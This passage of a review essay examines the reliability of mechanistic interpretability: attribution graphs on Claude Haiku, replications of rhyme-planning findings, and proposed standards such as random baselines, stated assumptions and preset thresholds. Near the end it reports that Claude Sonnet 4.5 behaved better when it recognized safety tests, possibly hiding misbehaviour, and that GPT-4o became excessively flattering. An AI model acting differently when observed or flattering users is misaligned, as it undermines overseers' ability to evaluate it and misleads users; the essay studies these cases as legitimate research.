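Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough, and "satisfying" is their own judgement, but few papers in the field give any success rate. They call their case studies "existence proofs" and "undoubtedly a biased sample", and say that even the successful ones reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic also acknowledged in its public summary that some of the mechanisms may be artefacts of the tools, and that it took a few hours of human work to understand how the model handled a prompt of only tens of words.

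The failures are not random. Ameisen and colleagues describe several kinds:

- The graphs take attention patterns as given, so they can't explain why the model looked where it did. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced Haiku's answer, "B", mainly to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It did not show how the model had recognized 1945 as the right year.
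- Error terms can hide almost everything. They made up nearly all the nodes for a request for malware written in scrambled letters, so nobody could trace why the model refused.
- A feature may matter because something else has switched it off. Haiku has "can't answer" features that known names suppress, and inactive features don't appear in a graph by default.

The successes therefore over-represent ordinary text and behaviours whose interesting step doesn't depend on where the model directs its attention.

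A mechanism found on one prompt may also be less general than its label suggests. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The diagram for each prompt could have had a box labelled "say 'during'" that contained different features each time.

Lindsey and colleagues made a similar check by asking the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three pruned graphs. This supports a shared mechanism, though its parts vary in importance.

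### Planning in other models

Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the rhyme experiment on Haiku, because the model and its transcoder are private. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2026) object that the evidence consists of "a small number of persuasive examples" from one closed model. Other developers have built open versions of the tools. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reproduces the method, but not the findings about Haiku. It reports training cross-layer transcoders and producing attribution graphs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, with about 95% graph completeness, a measure of how much of the nodes' input comes from features rather than error terms.

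Maar and colleagues used a simpler technique on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They averaged a model's activations over lines that end in one rhyme, did the same for another rhyme, and added the difference between the averages to the activations at a single token. This changed the rhyme in every model when the token was the last word of the first line, but when it was the line break, the effect was pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

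Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal. However, changing the activations at the first line's last word could change the rhyme even without a plan, because the model might attend to that word only when it needs a rhyme. They therefore also tested whether the earlier words of the second line lead towards its rhyme. They removed the first line and the second line's final word, then had the model supply a new final word. In every model, the new word belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. This is better evidence, but a model could pass the test by choosing its rhyme only a few words ahead. For example, "light" is easy to guess after "bathed in golden".

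*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter standard for planning. The model must have an internal representation of the planned word that causes it both to produce the word later and to write a context that suits it. Some Qwen 3 models met both conditions in simple sentences. For example, features for "accountant" helped the 14-billion-weight model choose "an" instead of "a" before the word. The study is also a follow-up from the original team, since Ameisen was a lead author on *Circuit Tracing*.

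Couplets gave a different result. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme features at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of about 60%. But the rewritten lines made the new rhyme no easier to reach than the original lines did. According to their graphs, the model writes most of the second line with little planning, detects that the end is near, and then retrieves the rhyme sound from the first line. In a minority of couplets, the largest models also had features for a specific word just before a short phrase such as "in the night". Planning over such short distances could also explain much of Maar and colleagues' result.

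Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested whether information about the rhyme is present at the line break and whether the model uses it. In the largest Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models they tested, a simple classifier could predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. They then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma 3 27B, this changed the rhyme in up to 63% of lines (95% interval 48% to 78%). In Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, it had almost no effect, and the models relied on the last word of the first line instead. Of these three models, only Gemma therefore used the line break as Haiku does.

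In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) makes the most detailed attempt to reproduce the position experiment, testing four models with up to 2.6 billion weights. Injecting a word at the line break had a strong effect, but a different one from what Lindsey and colleagues saw. In one setup with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases, and the rhyme at the end of the line didn't change to match. Simply forcing the model to output the word would have this effect, which makes Haiku's result more impressive by comparison.

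Jacopin's search selected features that directly promote a word, so they might have been the wrong ones. Another experiment avoided this problem by replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that differed only in its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement, a difference that chance could explain. An earlier version of the study concluded that the models improvise. After reviewers objected, Jacopin changed this to "not recovered", because the models are far smaller than Haiku and planning may appear only at a larger scale.

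Jacopin also complains that Lindsey and colleagues did not report how strongly they steered in the rhyme experiment. In the small models, the best strength varied from 1 to 25. In one setup, the target word's probability rose 3.5-fold with one feature chosen for the injection and 33,860-fold with another. Even the larger increase brought the probability to only 0.9%, so a ratio alone can make a weak effect look dramatic.

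### Claims of existence and claims of typicality

Selection does not undermine a claim that something happened at least once. If Haiku planned "rabbit" on one prompt, discarding other prompts does not change that. But selection can raise the chance that the chosen case is a false positive. If an intervention has a 1% chance of confirming a wrong diagram by luck, and researchers test four wrong diagrams and publish whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 4%. This is a much smaller problem than the one Casper described, in which researchers can search thousands of possible circuits. If Lindsey and colleagues chose their cases before running the interventions, as they intended, selecting prompts did not raise the chance of a false positive.

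The rhyme case is well supported as a claim of existence. The evidence is several successful interventions, a random sample of 25 poems, and a result that contradicted the researchers' expectation. But such a claim is hard for outsiders to refute, because Haiku could have planned its rhymes even if no other model did. The claim about Haiku on this particular prompt is falsifiable, but only by someone with access to the model.

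Lindsey and colleagues sometimes go further. They write that Haiku "routinely" uses several intermediate steps of reasoning and "often" activates features for planned words in poems. The claim about poems has some support, since they found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. Supporting "routinely" would require a similar count on prompts that weren't selected for giving clear graphs. The charge of cherry-picking does apply to a claim like that, however good the individual cases are. The later studies of rhyming show the risk of generalizing, because a reader who took Haiku as typical would have wrongly expected Llama 3.1 70B to rely on the line break for its rhyme.

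## Why the criticism returned, and the standards now proposed

Critics of circuits and attribution graphs in the 2020s have complained about selected examples and missing baselines. Leavitt and Morcos made similar complaints about heatmaps and single neurons in 2020. Perhaps the criticism returned because circuits researchers had forgotten the earlier version or never knew about it.

### Whether circuit researchers forgot

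The best evidence for forgetting comes from a history of the field, *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024). It describes two communities that studied language models separately. The older one grew out of research on language processing. Its members were analysing networks by 2016, held a dedicated workshop in 2018, and had their own track at a leading conference by 2020. The newer one began with circuits in image networks and turned to language models in 2021. Many of its members joined from outside language research because they feared that AI could threaten human existence. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some people in AI safety opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities.

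The newcomers missed some useful lessons. In 2018 and 2019, researchers in the older community found that a badly designed classifier could appear to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start their reading lists in 2021 or 2022. An influential 2022 guide credited activation patching to a paper from that year, although other researchers had applied it to neural networks in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community and support their account with examples and complaints on social media, not a count of citations in newer papers.

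The founders of circuit research, however, clearly knew about the criticism. According to the same history, Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which many researchers had come to doubt. *Zoom In* cited sceptical results and called circuits falsifiable seven months before Leavitt and Morcos published. Leavitt and Morcos were apparently not convinced, since they listed *Zoom In* among work that relies on visualization. Olah and Jermyn were still answering the demand for numbers in 2024.

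Forgetting therefore explains the founders' choices poorly, though it better explains the habits of people who joined later. Even the newcomers had not forgotten everything, since Anthropic's researchers compared a trained model with one with random weights in 2023.

By 2025 the criticism had become part of the field's agenda. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) warns against treating hypotheses as conclusions. Its co-authors include Casper, who had accused circuit researchers of cherry-picking, and Nanda and Lindsey, whose work critics have questioned.

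### Possible causes

The reasons the problems persisted are conjecture, because nobody has tested the proposed causes against each other. One proposed cause is that researchers published on forums, which let them avoid reviewers who knew the older literature. But formal review would not have been enough to prevent the problems. A third of the conference papers that Nauta and colleagues examined offered only anecdotal evidence, and the saliency methods that failed on random networks had also appeared in academic publications.

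Another possible explanation is labour. The curve detector team spent months on ten neurons, and careful validation of a larger circuit could take far longer. This helps explain why researchers study few cases, but not why they omit checks that take little work, such as running a simple classifier on a randomized network.

The lack of ground truth is probably more important, because a plausible explanation can last for years when researchers can't check it against the truth. A programmer who misreads a program can run it and compare the result with a known answer, but nobody has a list of the true features of a language model. Researchers can build small networks whose mechanism they know, as in the tests of circuit methods, but success on these may not carry over to large models.

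Finally, *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that replications and small corrections take time but bring little prestige. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how much the lack of prestige discourages researchers from checking each other's results.

### Comparing an explanation with its alternatives

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, which a researcher should compare with alternatives and report with its uncertainty. In the simplest version, the alternative is that the network has learned nothing. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to B randomized copies, then calculates

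p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 20 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 4/21, or 0.19, which is weak evidence that training made a difference.

In one experiment, the researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize favourable film reviews from each layer of BERT. The classifiers did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained network, but at no layer did they do significantly better than classifiers trained on the randomized copies. When the task was to identify parts of speech, classifiers trained on the middle layers beat those trained on the copies. The test can therefore reject a weak finding without rejecting every finding.

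It would have revealed the problem with guided backpropagation on X-rays, and it would have given readers reason not to treat high label scores as evidence of what a language model had learned. Twenty copies are enough for a single test, but a researcher who tests 12 layers and corrects for the number of tests needs a p of at most 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 copies. That is manageable for a simple classifier but takes a lot of compute for sparse autoencoders, because each copy needs its own autoencoder.

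*The Dead Salmons* calls this test a very low bar, since an explanation can beat a random network and still be wrong. The larger proposal is to specify three things: the questions an explanation should answer, the kinds of explanation allowed, and the way to measure errors. The best explanation e is then the one with the lowest average error,

L(e) = E[D(q(C), S_e(q))].

Here q is a question about the network C on the chosen task, q(C) is the true answer, S_e(q) is the answer the explanation predicts, and D measures the difference. The average is over all the chosen questions.

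Suppose a network can do a task by either of two routes, A or B. One researcher proposes that the network uses A, another that it uses B, and a third that either is enough. The table shows whether the network can still do the task after each ablation, and what each explanation predicts.

| Routes removed | Network | "A does it" | "B does it" | "Either is enough" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
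| A | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Both | No | No | No | No |

If all four experiments count equally, the first two explanations are wrong a quarter of the time and the third is never wrong. If the researchers run only the first and last experiments, none of the three explanations is ever wrong. The evidence then doesn't identify a best explanation, and more data of the same kind won't help.

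This is the problem that Méloux and colleagues found in their tiny XOR networks, where many explanations passed the tests. *The Dead Salmons*, which shares three authors with that work, traces much of the field's unreliability to it. The remedy is to ask more discriminating questions or to report all the explanations that remain possible. But more questions require more experiments, and the framework doesn't determine which questions matter. Researchers could still choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, but readers could see the choice.

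### Stating the assumptions behind causal claims

A cheaper proposal asks researchers to write down what their causal conclusions depend on. Lin and Liu take the idea from economics, where researchers who claim that a policy caused some outcome normally state the assumptions that justify the claim. This has not ended disputes among economists, but it gives them something specific to dispute. For interpretability papers, Lin and Liu propose five requirements:

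1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
2. If it does, name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a section of their own, with the evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, test it, estimate the effect of violating it, or say what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the main assumptions failed.

They illustrate this with the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues, who discovered it, would have had to state that the circuit contains every route by which GPT-2 does the task, that patching does not activate routes the model does not normally use, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues later challenged the second assumption by patching a direction that the network did not normally use. If Wang and colleagues had stated that assumption, reviewers could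 have asked for a test in 2022.

The same rule could have prompted earlier tests of sparse autoencoders. Researchers who treated the autoencoders' features as the model's own basic parts were assuming that another autoencoder would find much the same parts. Lin and Liu cite a later study in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one.

They audited ten papers and found current practice far from this standard. They judged that none fully tested an assumption of this kind, though three offered a partial check. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without stating the necessary assumptions, and three more did so in part. The other two kept the score separate from the assumptions, but both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

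Some of the ratings are debatable. Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for Wang and colleagues, who had checked whether their circuit was complete and reported large gaps. That check bears directly on the assumption that the circuit contains every route, although Wang and colleagues didn't describe it that way.

The second audit, of 30 papers, is weaker evidence than its size suggests. The coders read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, so they could not tell whether the full papers had sections on assumptions. The number of papers that substituted a score for an assumption was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements between the coders. But the case for the rule does not depend on these numbers, because a causal conclusion needs assumptions regardless of how many papers state them.

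Testing the assumptions can take far more work than writing the section. Lin and Liu accept that authors might fill the section with standard phrases. Authors can also get around the rule by avoiding causal language, but that would be an improvement only if readers stopped drawing causal conclusions too.

### Reviewing papers after publication

Peer review usually ends when a paper is published, but many problems with interpretability results emerge later. Lan and colleagues begin with two peer-reviewed papers, from 2023 and 2024, on how small networks learn group operations, which include some kinds of addition. The papers reached conflicting conclusions about the mechanism. A third paper found that both were partly right but could not be compared directly because their methods differed.

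Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers can post replications, failed experiments and criticisms that are too small for a paper, and revise them at any time. Users would turn recurring lessons into short guidelines, each with a page for evidence and objections. Under one draft guideline against cherry-picking, researchers would test random samples or full datasets and report the negative cases. The guidelines would set minimum requirements, and meeting them would not certify that a study is correct.

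The platform would also record which claims depend on which others. For example, three automated search methods had looked faulty because of errors in a reference circuit. When Miller and colleagues corrected the circuit, such a record could have triggered a warning to everyone following the earlier finding.

Continuous review could also collect the scattered attempts to reproduce Haiku's rhyme planning and show which models and methods gave which result. It would help less when researchers agree on the data but not on what to call it, as in the dispute over Makelov and colleagues' use of the word "illusion".

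The platform mainly requires people's time. Lan and colleagues hope that public records of reviews and partial contributions will help people's careers, as contributions to open-source software do. They acknowledge that the platform depends on active users it does not yet have. They also suggest that AI agents could trace chains of claims and rerun code while humans check the results. This would reduce the labour but add another system to verify.

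### Falsifiable, reproducible and predictive

Lee and colleagues connect three scientific standards to three uses of interpretability. To repair a known fault, researchers need a falsifiable explanation, so that a failed repair counts against it. To detect bad reasoning behind a correct answer, they must be able to reproduce the finding in new runs and on somewhat different inputs. To anticipate faults nobody has seen, they need an explanation that predicts where those faults will occur.

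Their ratings of four families of methods show no family that meets all three standards.

| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottleneck models | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention patterns | No | No | No |
| Probing | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

The standards are mainly useful together. Guided backpropagation can produce the same outline of a bird every time, even from a random network, and a classifier can reliably extract sentiment from random activations. Reproducing a result therefore doesn't establish that it explains anything.

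Testing predictions on new cases can separate rival explanations better than repeating an experiment on the same data. In Lee and colleagues' imaginary translation model, every doctor in the training data is a man and every man is a doctor, so repeating an experiment on those data would never show whether a neuron stands for "doctor" or "male", but testing a sentence about a female doctor could. Lee and colleagues suggest that researchers could find such cases before anyone reports a problem, by noticing that the model's representations of gender and profession overlap and writing test sentences that separate the two.

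This example is hypothetical, and "overlapping" needs a definition. Lee and colleagues point out that the angle between two directions is one possible measure, but that other measures would predict different failures. A researcher would have to choose a measure before seeing the new results.

If researchers had applied these standards earlier, they would have tested BERT's neuron 221 on several collections of text before deciding that it responds to questions about songs. They would also have tried sentences about Thursday before accepting the label "days of the week". Meeting the standards requires extra training runs and, above all, new test inputs that differ from the original ones in the right way. Finding those inputs requires knowing the rival explanations.

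### Thresholds fixed in advance

Several disputes in earlier cases arose because researchers had not said what result would count as failure. Neither the curve detector team nor the discoverers of the indirect-object circuit had set a pass mark for their main scores. Mahale's preregistered study of that circuit did set one. So did McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, who fixed four thresholds before analysing a tiny transformer that checks whether brackets match:

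- The model's output probabilities must differ from those of the proposed algorithm by less than 0.0001, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions.
- After harmless differences such as the order of units are removed, the squared difference between the model's weights and the proposed ones must average less than 0.001, even in the worst-matching set of weights.
- Predicted and measured effects of patching single components must have a correlation above 0.99.
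- Predicted and measured losses after ablating single components must also have a correlation above 0.99.

The first result missed its threshold by a factor of 1.74. The other three passed, but McCann acknowledges that they passed trivially. The proposed weights were a simplified form of the trained network's own weights, so they were almost certain to match.

McCann had planned to predict each effect from the gradient at the component's normal activation, but in three of five networks the predictions correlated negatively with the measured effects. A simple example shows how this method can fail. Suppose the loss is (a − 3)², where a is a component's activation, and training has settled on a = 3, where the gradient is zero. The method predicts that replacing 3 with the average value, 0, will not change the loss, but the loss rises from 0 to 9.

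McCann then replaced the method with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient along the whole path from one value to the other. This gives exactly 9 in the example. But it always gives the true difference, apart from small rounding errors, because adding up a function's rate of change recovers its total change. The resulting correlation above 0.99 therefore confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether the proposed mechanism is right.

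McCann put the thresholds to a real test by using one network to predict the effects of interventions in others that had been trained separately. The correlations were 0.52 to 0.69, far below the threshold. This failure led to the new hypothesis that the networks represent the same information in coordinates rotated relative to each other. When McCann rotated one network's activations to match another's, a sparse autoencoder trained on the first network worked almost as well on the second.

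With thresholds, researchers would have had to reach a clear verdict on the curve detector and the indirect-object circuit. Thresholds are easy to write down but hard to choose well, and they are only as reliable as the measurements they apply to. McCann's open account of the replacement shows why researchers should also report every later change to the plan.

### Putting falsifiability into the definition

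Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further and make falsifiability part of the field's definition. They count an explanation as mechanistic interpretability only if it concerns the neural network itself and not the surrounding software, refers to real things inside the network, describes a continuous chain of causes from input to output, and is falsifiable.

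A companion paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, explains the last condition as a requirement to make testable predictions. It also recommends explanations that are hard to vary, meaning that their defenders can't easily adjust them to fit awkward results. Such an explanation E is better than any slightly altered version by the measure

hv(E) = log Acc(E) − k(E).

Acc(E) is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data, and k(E) measures its complexity.

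Suppose a researcher measures both terms in bits. The label "wheels" has a complexity of 20 and a log accuracy of −100, so its score is −120. Adding "and clock faces" raises the complexity to 30 but improves the log accuracy to −60, so the score rises to −90 and the addition is worthwhile. Adding "and sliced lemons" as well raises the complexity to 40 and improves the log accuracy only to −57, so the score falls to −97. The researcher should reject this second addition as an excuse for a few stray results.

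This would help with disputes such as the one over whether a single shape explains InceptionV1's neuron for cats and cars. A vague label might be short, but it would score badly if it didn't predict which images activate the neuron. Complexity is hard to measure, though, because "V-shaped contour" is simple in English but may be complicated to describe in pixels.

Changing a definition is easy, but it does little to make researchers test their claims. The definition would exclude claims that no observation could refute, but a falsifiable claim can remain untested for years. It also assumes more agreement than exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that a trained network contains its own ideal explanation, which researchers should try to match step by step. *The Dead Salmons* holds that there is no single correct explanation, because the best one depends on its purpose. The two views differ less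 in practice, since Ayonrinde and Jaburi also accept that the right level of precision depends on what the user wants to do.

### Usefulness as a rival standard

Some researchers think the field should worry less about whether an account of a mechanism is true and more about whether it helps with a real task. Sharkey and colleagues consider the highest test of an explanation to be whether it is useful enough to compete with other methods. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made usefulness its main standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team announced that it had stopped pursuing a complete account of how networks work, though it did not argue that such work should stop. The team now judges most research by proxy tasks, measurable tasks where success should indicate progress towards making advanced AI safe.

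The DeepMind team drew this lesson from its own work on sparse autoencoders. For much of 2024 it tried to reproduce activations more accurately with fewer active features. The numbers improved, but the team could not tell what that meant for understanding a model. It learned more from testing its prediction that classifiers built from a few autoencoder features would perform better on unfamiliar data, which turned out to be largely false.

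Its main example of success is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found that the model's rate of misbehaviour on existing safety tests had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to the summary of a talk by Nanda (2025) in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, this simple technique was more effective than complex ones.

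Usefulness is an attractive standard because it is usually clear when a method fails to beat a simpler alternative on the task. Doshi-Velez and Kim had already asked for this kind of evaluation in 2017, and the experiments with users of saliency maps show its value.

But success on a task doesn't show why the method worked. The rise to 8% could mean that the model had been hiding bad behaviour during tests, or that changing its activations made it behave worse in general. To tell which, researchers need to compare the result with the effect of other directions applied at the same strength, which is again a test of an explanation. Lan and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a method "steers well" must define the phrase and check that the benchmark resembles real use.

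Researchers can also start to treat a proxy task as the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of the DeepMind proposal, supports the change but warns that the more researchers optimize a proxy, the further it may drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more hostile, arguing that a field that tries to pursue both understanding and measurable control will end up pursuing only the measurements. It is too early to know whether this prediction about researchers' behaviour is right.

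Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants both deeper theory and more practical successes. Potts thinks interpretability has already helped to improve models, but in August 2025 could not point to a clear success for safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people detected the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, circuit analysis played no part. Potts would therefore rely mainly on behavioural tests in the near term, but still invest in understanding models' internals, because those tests will eventually fail as situations become more adversarial.
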